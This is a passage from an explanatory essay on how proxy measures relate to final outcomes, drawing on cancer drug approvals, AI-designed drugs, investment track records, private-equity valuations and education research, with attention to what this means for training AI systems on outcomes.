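| Approved on a proxy, and later trials have not shown longer survival | 109 | 28% |
| Approved on a proxy, and no randomised trial has reported survival | 130 | 33% |
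| Withdrawn | 28 | 7% |

Later trials tested survival for 147 of the drugs approved on a proxy and found a benefit for only 26 per cent of them.

That reading understates how well the proxies predict survival. Elbaz and colleagues counted a benefit only if it was statistically significant, and many of the trials were too small or too short to detect a modest one. Half of the later survival results had a hazard ratio of 0.78 or lower, meaning patients on the drug died at a rate at least 22 per cent below the comparison group's. Three-quarters had a ratio of 0.89 or lower. If the proxies carried no information about survival, the ratios should have clustered around 1. The results are consistent with proxies that usually predict the direction of a drug's effect on survival but are a poor guide to whether the benefit is large enough to matter.

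Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 indications (uses of a drug for a particular cancer) that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had judged the benefit verified for 51 of them, companies had withdrawn 16, and 23 still awaited confirmation. Randomised trials had shown longer survival for 27 and no survival benefit for 30. For the other 33, the effect on survival was unknown, in some cases because the only trials had no comparison group and in others because too few patients had died.

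Of the 51 verified indications, 25 had evidence that patients lived longer. The FDA converted the other 26 to regular approval on proxies, so a drug first approved for shrinking tumours could win regular approval for slowing their growth. The researcher Edward Cliff reports a similar gap in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*. Of 46 indications approved between 2013 and 2017, the FDA converted 63 per cent, but only 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit.

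A developer who trains a model on past drug programmes and treats approval as the final reward would be training it partly on another proxy, because only 125 of the 392 approvals (32 per cent) have so far gone to drugs with evidence of longer survival.

### How a drug can improve the proxy but not survival

A drug can slow a tumour and still shorten life through side effects, or slow it too briefly to matter. The measurement of its effect on the tumour can also be wrong. Everolimus, a drug for neuroendocrine tumours, improved progression-free survival in three trials but did not extend overall survival. Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs*, suggest that patients who left the analysis early may explain the difference. When a patient stops coming for scans, researchers count the time up to the last scan and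 then drop that patient from the calculation. They dropped 35 per cent of patients on everolimus and 20 per cent of the comparison group. If the missing patients on everolimus had left because of side effects and were doing badly, the ones who stayed would have made the drug look better than it was. Overall survival would be less affected, because researchers are much less likely to miss a death.

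Companies have also moved towards quicker proxies. Jamal and colleagues found that none of the 17 trials behind approvals for digestive-system cancers from 2006 to 2014 used response rate as the main measure, compared with 14 of 50 from 2015 to January 2025. Nivolumab received accelerated approval for liver cancer after tumours shrank in 14.3 per cent of patients. It later failed to beat the existing drug sorafenib in a randomised trial, and the company withdrew that use.

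Proxy-based approvals may have become less reliable during these years. Naci and colleagues estimate that 17 per cent of the older Americans who got early access to a cancer drug between 2012 and 2020 received it for a use that the company later withdrew. In 2020 alone the share was 25.8 per cent. Over-optimisation could explain this pattern, but so could slower confirmatory trials and slower action by the FDA, which Naci and colleagues suggest as possible reasons. A withdrawal also doesn't always mean that the drug failed. The maker of infigratinib, a drug for bile duct cancer, withdrew it because the company could not recruit enough patients for the confirmatory trial.

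Even overall survival has a credit-assignment problem, because years of later treatment decisions also affect how long a patient lives. In *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 trials of hormone-blocking drugs for prostate cancer. Two showed that the drugs extended life at a late stage of the disease, and the other 14 tested them at an earlier stage. A fair trial of earlier use would therefore have offered the drug to patients in the comparison group once their cancer progressed. In the trials of one such drug, abiraterone, between 42 and 78 per cent of comparison patients who had further treatment never got it. Those trials partly compared early use with no use, so they probably overstated the benefit of giving the drug early.

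### How strong a correlation is enough

A proxy can predict which patients will live longer without predicting which drugs will help them. Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues (2024) distinguish patient-level from trial-level correlation in *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms*. Patient-level correlation is high if patients who do well on the proxy tend to live longer. Trial-level correlation is high if treatments that improve the proxy more also extend life more. Extra heartbeats were correlated with survival at the patient level, and doctors assumed the correlation also held at the trial level.

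The same difference appears in follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer. Patients whose disease returns within two years tend to do badly, but the share of patients with an early return is a poor guide to whether a treatment extends life. In chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, the patient-level correlation between progression-free and overall survival is above 0.8, but the trial-level correlation is 0.75. Squaring 0.75 gives 0.56, so the effect on progression-free survival accounts for a little over half of the variation between trials in the effect on overall survival. One analysis of follicular lymphoma trials found a trial-level correlation of 0.38, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation.

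Statisticians haven't agreed on how high a correlation must be for a proxy to count as reliable. Simon and colleagues report that some accept anything above 0.5, while recent studies call a correlation strong above 0.8 and weak below 0.6. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care sets a stricter test, which van de Weerdt and colleagues describe. It treats a proxy as reliable only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies at or above 0.85, as invalid if the whole interval lies at or below 0.70, and as uncertain otherwise. The interval matters because a correlation based on a dozen trials can be high by chance.

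Trial-level correlation is also the better guide to how a proxy behaves once decisions aim at it. Drugs reached these trials partly because they had improved some proxy in earlier tests, so the correlation already reflects a good deal of selection. But it describes only the drugs tried so far. Van de Weerdt and colleagues want researchers to validate a proxy separately for each class of drug and each stage of treatment, and a new class starts with no trials.

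### Time saved and lives saved

Proxies tend to save the least time where researchers can check them most easily. In the trials behind the 87 approvals based on survival, patients in the comparison groups typically lived about 11 months, so it doesn't take long to get a survival result. Van de Weerdt and colleagues cite an analysis that found the time gained by using proxies in cancer trials "relatively limited". Naci and colleagues put the median length of a confirmatory trial at 17 months.

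In slow-growing cancers, a proxy can save researchers a decade of waiting. Simon and colleagues say a trial in slow-growing lymphoma would need to follow patients for ten years or more to measure survival. In one leukaemia trial, patients on the newer treatment went clearly longer without their disease getting worse, but after six years survival still did not differ significantly. Because so few patients die in such trials, researchers also struggle to validate a proxy. A developer who wants a quick, trustworthy reward will therefore find the best-tested proxies in the diseases where they save the least time.

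When a drug works, patients can die during even a short wait for it. Naci and colleagues estimate that accelerated approval gave 178,708 older Americans early access to cancer drugs and added 76,164 years of life by 2022, an average of about five months each. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, accounted for 68 per cent of those years. Of the 90 indications, 41 added no years of life and four were associated with a loss. The researchers used a model and assumed no gain where survival data were missing, so the estimates may understate the benefit.

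Approving drugs on proxies can therefore be worthwhile even if most drugs fall short of what their proxies predicted, as long as a few successes are large. The same is true of a learner that uses a proxy to choose what to try next, provided it finds out which choices failed. A learner that treats every improvement in the proxy as a success would draw the wrong conclusion about nearly half of these drugs.

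### Osimertinib after eight years

Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug sold as Tagrisso, is one of the clearest successes for proxies. The ADAURA trial gave the drug or a placebo to 682 patients after surgery to remove tumours with a mutation in the EGFR gene, which the drug targets. The main measure was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returned or the patient died. *Osimertinib in Resected EGFR-Mutated Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (Wu, Tsuboi and colleagues, 2020) reported the first results, in which the drug cut the rate of these events by 83 per cent among patients with stage II to IIIA disease. The FDA approved this use in December 2020, when nobody knew whether patients would live longer.

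Patients on osimertinib (Tagrisso) did live longer. AstraZeneca's *Tagrisso achieved unprecedented survival in early-stage EGFR-mutated lung cancer* (2023) reported that 88 per cent of patients on the drug were alive after five years. The eight-year results came out this September. 张 (2026), in *奥希替尼让早期EGFR突变肺癌患者持续获益*, reports that among patients with stage II to IIIA disease, about 74 per cent of those on osimertinib were still alive, compared with 58 per cent on the placebo, or about one more survivor for every six patients treated.

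The eight-year analysis is exploratory, according to both IASLC's *Eight-Year ADAURA Update Shows Sustained Overall Survival Benefit With Adjuvant Osimertinib* (2026) and The Cancer Letter's *Tagrisso increased OS in early-stage EGFR-mutated lung cancer* (2026). But the benefit is large, and it appeared even though many patients in the placebo group took osimertinib after their cancer came back. The proxy correctly indicated the direction of the effect on survival but was a poor guide to its size, since an 83 per cent reduction in recurrence or death accompanied a 47 per cent reduction in deaths.

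### Why so few companies check

Final results exist in cases like ADAURA because someone kept following the patients, but companies have little financial reason to do so. Penn LDI's *Policy recommendations for strengthening the accelerated approval program for oncology drugs* shows that prescribing rose by 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by only 1 point when the FDA later converted it to regular approval. A company makes most of its sales on the basis of the proxy, and a confirmatory trial puts those sales at risk.

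The delay can be longest for the drugs that work least well. Among the breast cancer indications that Naci and colleagues studied, those that extended survival averaged 16.3 months to reach regular approval, while the others averaged 36.4 months to reach it or leave the market. A learner that updated on results as they came in would see the successes first and be too optimistic until the rest arrived.

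A study published in *JAMA* in July suggests that the FDA often doesn't require the check. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of a proxy. When a drug gets regular approval instead of accelerated approval, patients can still get it, but the company has no obligation to confirm the benefit.

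### Late-stage cancer in screening trials

Trials of cancer screening take longer to show results than trials of cancer treatment because most participants are healthy. A screening trial that measures deaths usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of people and one to two decades, and by then the test may be obsolete. Researchers have proposed counting late-stage cancers instead. If screening finds tumours earlier, fewer people should reach a late stage, and that drop should appear years before any difference in deaths.

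*Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures across 57 trials. The last column applies the German test for a valid proxy to its results.

| Cancer | Trials | Correlation between effects on late-stage cancer and on deaths | 95% confidence interval | German test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 14 | 0.91 | 0.84 to 0.96 | Uncertain, by 0.01 |
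| Breast | 13 | 0.79 | 0.49 to 0.94 | Uncertain |
| Bowel | 11 | 0.58 | 0.27 to 0.93 | Uncertain |
| All cancers | 57 | 0.69 | 0.47 to 0.84 | Uncertain |

Half a century of trials has neither validated late-stage cancer as a proxy for any type of cancer nor ruled it out for any. The proxy comes very close to passing for lung cancer, while the bowel cancer data fit anything from a weak link to an excellent one. Rebolj and colleagues conclude that late-stage cancer has potential as a key outcome, but that researchers still need to learn when to measure it and when it is misleading.

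Diagnosing ovarian cancer earlier does not necessarily save lives. In a British trial of more than 200,000 women, a screening programme that began with a blood test reduced late-stage diagnoses by about 10 per cent, but Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* that it did not significantly reduce deaths. Earlier detection helps only if treatment works better at the earlier stage, and the tumours that screening caught at an earlier stage may have been too aggressive to cure anyway.

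This question now matters for blood tests that look for many cancers at once. NHS-Galleri, a trial of about 140,000 people in England, offered half of them the Galleri test once a year for three years. Its main measure was the number of stage III and IV cancers, so that the health service would not have to wait for mortality data. In February the test's maker, Grail, announced that the trial had missed its goal on this measure, but emphasised a fall in stage IV cancers alone. The number of stage IV cancers may turn out to be the better proxy. But choosing a measure after seeing the results is another way of aiming at a proxy, because a company can often find one that improved.

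In September a panel of FDA advisers voted in favour of approving Grail's Galleri test but wanted the company to remove claims of "early" detection, according to The Cancer Letter. The FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision, so the test could reach the US market before anyone knows whether it saves lives. For many of the cancers it screens for, there is no previous screening trial to show whether a shift to earlier-stage diagnosis reduces deaths.

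### What drug-design models learn from

AI systems that design drugs learn mostly from measures that take days or weeks. A laboratory can test how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, whether it dissolves, how quickly liver cells break it down and whether it poisons cells. Developers train one model to predict these results and use another to propose molecules that score well. Chemists then make and test the most promising ones, and the results improve the predictions.

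These measures are much further from a patient's survival than tumour size is. Even the safety tests are proxies. Laboratories routinely check whether a molecule blocks hERG, a channel that helps heart cells reset between beats, because many drugs that block it cause dangerous heart rhythms. Verapamil, an old blood-pressure drug, blocks hERG but rarely causes this problem, because its action on another channel offsets the effect. A model that rejected every hERG blocker would have rejected verapamil too.

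A program that searches millions of molecules also optimizes a proxy much harder than a chemist does. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*. They trained separate predictors on different halves of the same laboratory data and had a program design molecules that scored highly on one of them. The molecules scored noticeably lower on the other. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) replied in *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* that the predictors caused this gap, not the search, and that it closed with better predictors. Both results concern agreement between predictors, so neither shows whether the molecules would have helped patients.

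### AI-designed drugs in trials

If models mainly improve the measures they learn from, AI-designed drugs should do better in phase I, which tests safety and dose, than in phase II, which tests whether the biological idea was right. Early results fit this. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) counted 21 successes in 24 completed phase I trials, far above the usual 52 per cent, and 4 in 10 in phase II, where the usual rate is 29 per cent. Ten trials are too few to show a difference, since 4 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from 12 to 74 per cent. Bilodeau also notes that the phase I advantage may not last in later trials.

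| Drug | Disease | Main contribution of software | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Design of the molecule | Succeeded in phase III |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Choice of target and design of the molecule | In phase III |
| REC-994 | Abnormal blood vessels in the brain | Matching an existing molecule to the disease | Dropped after phase II |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Choice of target and design of the molecule | Failed in phase II |
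| VRG50635 | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Choice of target | Did not get beyond an early-stage trial |

Zasocitinib has gone furthest. The biotechnology company Nimbus designed it with simulation software from Schrödinger, and the Japanese company Takeda later bought the drug. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had met its main goals in two phase III trials. This is good evidence that software can help design a molecule, but little evidence that it can help choose a target, because another drug that blocks the same protein, TYK2, was already on the market. The trials also had an unusually convenient outcome. They measured how much of each patient's skin had cleared after 16 weeks, which is close to what patients want.

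The drug REC-994 shows how an early measure can mislead. The company Recursion found it by using software to compare images of diseased cells before and after treatment. After a year of a phase II trial, brain scans showed signs that the highest dose was shrinking the abnormal vessels, but patients did not report feeling better. Longer follow-up did not confirm the effect on the scans, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

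Rentosertib's best result is also an early measure. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a gain of 98.4 millilitres in lung capacity among 18 patients over 12 weeks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres. The trial tested three dosing schedules, and this one produced the largest gain. If all three had worked equally well and the results had differed only by chance, picking the highest would have overstated the effect by an average of nearly 40 millilitres.

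Some evidence supports using lung capacity as a proxy in this disease. The FDA approved pirfenidone, one of the standard drugs, largely because it slowed the loss of lung capacity. In its trials combined, about half as many patients died in the first year on the drug as on a placebo. But rentosertib acts on a different protein, so the link between lung capacity and survival may not hold for it.

The phase III trial probably won't settle this. If half of its 320 patients take a placebo and 7 per cent of them die within the year, as in one of the pirfenidone trials, that group will have about 11 deaths. If rentosertib halved the death rate, about 6 of the patients taking it would die, and a difference of 5 deaths could easily be due to chance. Insilico could therefore win approval with much the same survival data whether or not the drug saves lives.

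## How many results does it take to recognise skill? Evidence from investment

Drug researchers argue about what to measure. Investors have less of that problem, because their final outcome is an exact sum of money. But outcome-based training also needs results that show which decisions were good. When luck strongly affects the results, it can take decades to tell, even if the results are exact.

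### Sixteen years to recognise a good manager

CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* defines the information ratio as the return above a benchmark divided by the variability of that excess return. A fund manager who beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a year-to-year standard deviation of 4 points, has an information ratio of 0.5.

To judge whether the record is more than luck, a statistician divides the average margin by its standard error, the typical error in an average over that many years. The result is the t-statistic, and a common standard for ruling out luck is a value of about 2. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years, T. The t-statistic is therefore the information ratio (IR) times √T, which gives the length of record an investor needs:

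T = (t / IR)²

With a ratio of 0.5, a manager's expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 16 years, so about half of all managers this good will still be below 2 at that point. The last column gives the time needed for an 80 per cent chance of reaching 2.

| True information ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
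| 1 | 4 | 8 |

Few managers sustain a ratio of 1 for long. Wealthfront's *Quantifying Investing Skill* quotes a standard textbook that puts the top quarter of managers at 0.5 and the top tenth at 1. Morgan Stanley's *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* gives lower figures for long records, calling 0.10 good and 0.50 or better excellent. At a ratio of 0.10, the formula requires 400 years of results.

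Short records look better because luck affects them more. Morgan Stanley found that the top quarter of nearly 1,900 US share funds averaged a ratio of 0.87 over three years, while all the funds together averaged −0.20. If every fund's true ratio had been −0.20, luck alone would still have given the top quarter an average of about 0.5.

Checking results more often doesn't reveal skill any sooner. A manager with a yearly ratio of 0.5 has a monthly ratio of only 0.14, because a month's average gain is a twelfth of a year's, but its standard deviation is more than a quarter of a year's. The formula then gives 192 months, or 16 years again. Rewarding a model every month instead of every year would produce twelve times as many rewards, but it would take just as long to establish whether the model's strategy beat the market.

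### Luck and skill in private funds

These figures are for shares, which have a market price every trading day. Private equity firms raise money from pension funds and other large investors, buy companies and sell them years later. Their venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, and their buyout funds take over established ones. A fund typically lasts ten years, and a successful firm raises a new one every three to six years (Barber and Yasuda, 2015, *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*).

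*Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017) covers 1,924 funds that 831 firms raised between 1969 and 2001. All the funds had sold everything they owned, so their final returns were known.

The paper illustrates its method with 60 imaginary firms that make two investments each. Half of all the investments succeed. If only luck mattered, about 15 firms would have two successes, 30 would have one and 15 would have none. If the actual split is 20, 20 and 20, the firms must differ in skill. But it is still unclear which firms are skilled, because a firm with two successes has only a 70 per cent chance of truly belonging to the best third.

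The real data showed the same combination. Firms differed considerably in skill, and the top quarter had expected returns 7 to 8 percentage points a year higher than the bottom quarter. Over ten years, an extra 7 points a year roughly doubles the final sum. Yet in venture capital, lasting differences between firms accounted for only 3.5 per cent of the variation in fund returns. Shocks shared by a firm's overlapping funds accounted for 10 per cent, and events specific to a single fund accounted for the other 87 per cent.

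A venture capital firm with five past funds and a top-quarter record had a 37 per cent chance of being in the top quarter for skill, compared with 25 per cent for a firm picked at random. For buyout firms the figure was 47 per cent. Korteweg and Sørensen conclude that an investor needs to see at least 25 funds to identify a top venture capital firm with reasonable certainty. The median firm in the data had launched one fund, and at a rate of one every three to six years, a firm would take between 72 and 144 years to launch 25.

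"Reasonable certainty" is a generous description, because even with 50 past funds, more than any firm had, the chance for venture capital was only 53 per cent. By these estimates, a venture capital firm one standard deviation better than average has an information ratio of 0.19 per fund. Under the track-record formula, it would need about 110 separate funds to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

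This is also the best case for the investor, because the model assumes that a firm's skill never changes. But differences in skill between firms shrank during the period, so a firm could lose its advantage long before anyone had enough results to confirm that it had one.

The returns are what investors received after fees, which could hide some skill if the best firms charge more. *Do You Get What You See in Private Equity?* applies a similar method to returns before fees and finds a much wider gap between firms at the top and bottom quartiles, of 17 to 21 per cent for funds and 23 to 26 per cent for individual deals.

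Some investors do seem to recognise good firms. *Measuring Institutional Investors’ Skill at Making Private Equity Investments* (2019) finds that results vary more between investors than chance would produce, and that an increase of one standard deviation in skill adds one to two percentage points to annual returns. Investors could hardly identify good firms from past returns alone. Korteweg and Sørensen suggest that they also need to examine a firm's individual deals, its partners and the way it works. This gives some support to expert grading, although luck also affects the investors' own records.

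### What investors know when the next fund opens

Investors have to decide whether to back a firm's next fund before the current one finishes, because the firm usually asks for the money three to five years into the current fund's life. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) measured how much deciding this early matters in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, using data on 2,337 US funds raised between 1984 and 2015.

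They ranked each fund against others that started in the same year, then measured how often a top-quarter fund was followed by another. They did this once using the earlier fund's final result, or its latest value if it was still running at the end of 2020, and once using the figures investors had when they made their choice. If past results carried no information, the next fund would be in the top quarter about 25 per cent of the time.

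| Type of fund | Next fund also in top quarter, judged by final result | Next fund also in top quarter, judged by figures at fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital, all years | 45.1% | 33.5% |
| Venture capital, after 2000 | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| Buyout, all years | 35.4% | 26.5% |
| Buyout, after 2000 | 33.6% | 24.0% |

Choosing recent buyout funds by the record available at the time was no better than picking at random, mainly because funds' rankings change as they age. Only 54 per cent of the buyout funds that showed top-quarter figures during fundraising finished in the top quarter.

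Firms also choose when to ask investors for money for a new fund. After 2000, only 10 per cent of the new buyout funds in this comparison came from firms whose current fund was in the bottom quarter at the time. Investors therefore saw few weak records to compare with the strong ones, and rarely learned how a firm with a weak record would have performed with more money.

The evidence from venture capital is more encouraging. Investors who backed firms whose performance figures were in the top quarter at fundraising ended up, on average, with 1.81 times as much as if they had put the same money in the S&P 500 index of US shares. For firms in the bottom quarter, the multiple was 1.01. The gap narrowed after 2000, when the multiples were 1.37 and 1.05.

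This finding is compatible with Korteweg and Sørensen's finding that luck dominates venture capital, because choosing firms by a signal too weak to identify any one skilled firm can still raise the average return of a portfolio of many firms. Some of the apparent conflict may come from companies held by more than one of a firm's funds, since Harris and colleagues did not remove the effect of this overlap in the same way. But venture capital returns also persisted when they compared each fund with the one before last, which is less likely to own the same companies. A model could also benefit from a weak signal if it made enough separate choices.

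### Valuing companies before they are sold

The figures that investors see at fundraising depend heavily on the estimated value of companies the fund still owns. These interim valuations are the usual proxy for realised returns, and they work much like a value function. SBAI's *Private Market Valuations* (2025) defines fair value as the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale on the day. Since no sale takes place, the firm estimates that price from the company's sales and profits and from the market value of similar companies. Outside consultants and auditors often help, but they rely on information from companies the fund controls.

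The wait for a real price can last longer than the ten-year term in a fund's contract. At the end of 2020, unsold companies still made up 49 per cent of the total value of US venture capital funds raised in 2010 and 31 per cent of the value of those raised in 2008, according to Harris and colleagues.

*How Fair are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?*, by Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke, compares valuations with the cash that investors later received, using the full history of 761 investments by CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Valuations were about 35 per cent too low on average, but they rose during fundraising and gradually fell back afterwards. This variation matters because investors could correct for a constant error, and a constant error would not change the ranking of funds. Performance reported during fundraising had little power to predict final returns,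 though it did better when the researchers measured it against the stock market.

Firms have a strong reason to look good when they are raising their next fund. Barber and Yasuda studied more than 800 US funds and found that buyout firms with a top-quarter fund raised another at 5.7 times the rate of firms with a bottom-quarter fund. For venture capital, the figure was 4.5 times. The pressure has probably grown since. Pipeline Road's *Fundraising Outlook 2026* quotes figures from the consultancy Bain showing that buyout fundraising fell by 16 per cent in 2025, to $395 billion, and that 23 per cent fewer funds finished raising money.

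A peak during fundraising can occur without anyone inflating a valuation, because a firm might sell its best company at a good price and then approach investors while the news is fresh. Barber and Yasuda tested this explanation by separating funds that had already sold many companies from those that had not. The peak was clearest among funds with many sales, which fits the explanation. However, it also appeared among little-known firms with few sales, and these firms cut their valuations more often and by more after raising the money.

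Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2016), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, think that tests like these can find manipulation where there is none, because errors in measuring a fund's performance depend on its past cash flows and on the market. They studied 2,071 funds using a method designed to avoid this problem, and still found that some weak firms boosted their valuations around the time they would have been fundraising. But these firms mostly failed to raise another fund, while the best funds seemed to understate their value. In a survey they cite, 30 per cent of investors said they made their own estimates of what unsold companies were worth.

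Later studies also disagree. The finance professor Niklas Hüther confirmed the peak in 121 US buyout funds but found no inflation in the individual deals, according to Institutional Investor's *Private Equity Managers Are More Honest Than You Think*. *Private equity fund valuation management during fundraising* (Baik, 2022) did find inflation in European buyout funds, most of all at firms with weak reputations. The cause of the peak is therefore less well established than the peak itself, but most of the evidence for inflation concerns weak or little-known firms, which have the least to lose.

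Interim valuations are therefore more reliable than they might have been, partly because investors treat them with suspicion. A training algorithm that used them without adjustment would reward firms that exaggerate. Investors judging lesser-known firms give more weight to cash already paid out, which is harder to fake, and the algorithm could do the same. It could also wait for later valuations, which are more accurate, though waiting would slow its learning. UK Private Capital's *Private Markets Valuations* describes research in which valuations were less accurate early in a fund's life, when managers tend to keep them close to the purchase price.

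### Many deals in one economy

Making more independent investments each year can shorten the time needed to distinguish skill from luck. A model that makes one investment a year with an information ratio of 0.1 needs 400 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. If it made 100 independent investments a year, its yearly ratio would be 0.1 × √100 = 1, and it would need only four years.

Investments made in the same year are rarely independent. If the results of any two have a correlation of just 0.05, 100 of them provide only as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the record needed to recognise skill grows from four years to 24. With 2,000 investments a year, it is still just over 20 years. No number of deals can bring it below 20, because the luck they share does not average out within a year. The results of the last investments would then take up to another decade to arrive.

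The shared part can be very large. According to Harris and colleagues, US venture capital funds raised in 1996 earned an average of 92 per cent a year, while those raised in 1999 lost almost 4 per cent a year. The 1996 funds could sell their investments during the dot-com boom, but the 1999 funds were still buying when it ended. A model trained on the raw returns of the 1996 funds would have received a high reward for almost any habit those investors had.

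Comparing each investment with others from the same year removes the luck that affects them all. GRPO similarly compares attempts at the same problem. But a firm's funds also tend to share a strategy, such as a preference for one industry or region, so they share some luck that this comparison doesn't remove. When Korteweg and Sørensen allowed for each venture capital fund's starting year, 57 per cent of the variation from shared shocks remained. Across all the types of fund they studied, overlap between a firm's funds produced an average of 44 per cent of the apparent link between its successive results.

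An AI investor could have this problem more severely than any human firm. A thousand copies of one model would share the same preferences and blind spots, so a developer might learn less from their deals than from those of a thousand different people. Giving the copies different strategies would help, as would spreading the deals over many years, though that would take longer.

A developer can also ask whether one kind of decision affects returns across many firms, which is easier to answer than whether one investor has skill. Harris and colleagues studied buyout firms that moved from their original style of fund into a new one. They had only 25 such funds with a known predecessor, but these returned about 24 per cent less than other buyout funds after adjusting for starting year, past performance and growth in size, with a t-statistic of 3.3. Pooling 25 funds across firms was enough to detect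 this large effect, although 25 funds from a single firm would take about a century to collect and still reveal little about its skill. The finding may not generalise far, since venture capital funds in a new style did about as well as the rest.

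## Do early gains predict later ones? Evidence from education

Investors struggle to recognise skill because a single firm produces so few results. Schools produce millions of results a year, and researchers can sometimes assign children to classrooms or programmes by lottery. The difficulty in education is that a test score can stand in for adult earnings only if gains in scores predictably lead to gains in earnings. In practice, most early gains fade, though some effects reappear in adulthood and a few turn into harm.

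### Project STAR's kindergarten classes

Between 1985 and 1989, Project STAR randomly assigned 11,571 children and their teachers at 79 Tennessee schools to classrooms within their schools, some with about 15 children and others with about 22. Two decades later, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues matched 95 per cent of the children to US tax records for *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (2011).

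The researchers measured the quality of a classroom by the average score of a child's classmates at the end of the first year. This average reflects the influence of the teacher, the other children and anything else that affected the whole class. Children in a kindergarten class one standard deviation better than average scored 6.27 percentiles higher at the end of that year. A year later the advantage was 1.50 percentiles, and by fourth grade it was no longer statistically significant. Yet at ages 25 to 27 these children earned $483 a year more, about 3 per cent of average earnings.

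The classrooms' effect on kindergarten scores predicted a gain of $588, which was only about a fifth too high, but their effect on fourth-grade scores predicted a gain of less than $50. Four more years of data made the prediction much worse, whereas valuations of private companies become more accurate as a fund ages.

The correlation between kindergarten scores and later earnings was also a fair guide to how much earnings rose when a better classroom raised scores, a test that many cancer proxies fail. Among children with similar parents, those who scored one percentile higher earned $94 more at age 27. When a better classroom raised scores by one percentile, earnings rose by about $76.

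The score was much less useful for judging individual classrooms. Only about a fifth of the variance in classrooms' effects on earnings came through their measured effects on scores. A school system that copied its highest-scoring classrooms would probably raise earnings, but it would miss most of what made some classrooms better than others at raising them. Small classes raised test scores and increased college enrolment at age 20 by 1.8 percentage points. They had no clear effect on earnings at 27, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful gain.

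### Teachers' value-added and Rothstein's objection

Chetty and colleagues could not determine how much of a good classroom's effect came from the teacher. Value-added measures are meant to isolate the teacher's contribution. A teacher's value-added is the difference between pupils' actual scores and those predicted from their earlier results and backgrounds. If a class is predicted to average 50 and averages 54, the teacher's value-added that year is 4.

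In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (2014), Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff linked school and tax records for more than a million children. Pupils of primary teachers with high value-added were more likely to attend college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 per cent with an average one would raise the present value of pupils' lifetime income by about $250,000 per classroom, or $10,000 each in a class of 25. In an earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), they estimated that one year with a teacher one standard deviation better raises earnings at age 28 by about 1 per cent.

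These results hold only if value-added measures teachers rather than pupils. Schools don't usually assign pupils by lottery, and if a head teacher gives the keenest children to a favourite colleague, their progress will look like that colleague's work. In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein tested for this by estimating the "effect" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade scores. Carrell and West (2010) report in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* that he found large effects. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect pupils' scores from the year before, so schools must have been sorting pupils in ways the method missed.

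Chetty and colleagues checked their value-added measure against information from parents' tax records that the model had not used, and found no evidence of bias. They also found that when a teacher with high value-added moved to a new school or grade, scores in that grade rose by about as much as the measure predicted.

Rothstein repeated this second check in North Carolina and got the same result. But the pupils in those grades had also become better prepared before the new teacher taught them. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the variance due to bias was 10 to 35 per cent as large as the variance in teachers' real effects. He also found that the results for adult outcomes depended on which control variables were used, and concluded that these results could not support strong claims.

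The reply was that earlier scores are a poor test of the value-added estimates, because the estimates are based partly on the same data. A teacher who moves from fourth grade to fifth may have taught some of the same students the year before, so those students' fourth-grade scores reflect that teacher's work.

Even at Rothstein's highest estimate of the bias, teachers' real effects vary nearly three times as much as the bias does, so the measure is a good deal of help in estimating teachers' effects on test scores. The link between those effects and earnings is less certain, because pupils were not assigned to teachers by lottery.

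### Behaviour, arrests and college

Teachers also change things that tests don't measure. Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, used absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils repeated ninth grade as signs of skills such as self-control. Teachers who improved these were often not the ones who raised test scores, and teachers' effects on behaviour predicted high school completion better than their effects on test scores did.

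*The Effects of Teacher Quality* links school records from North Carolina to arrest and court records. Teachers' effects on test scores were unrelated to whether their pupils were later arrested, but were associated with college attendance. Teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also lowered their pupils' future arrests and improved their later academic results.

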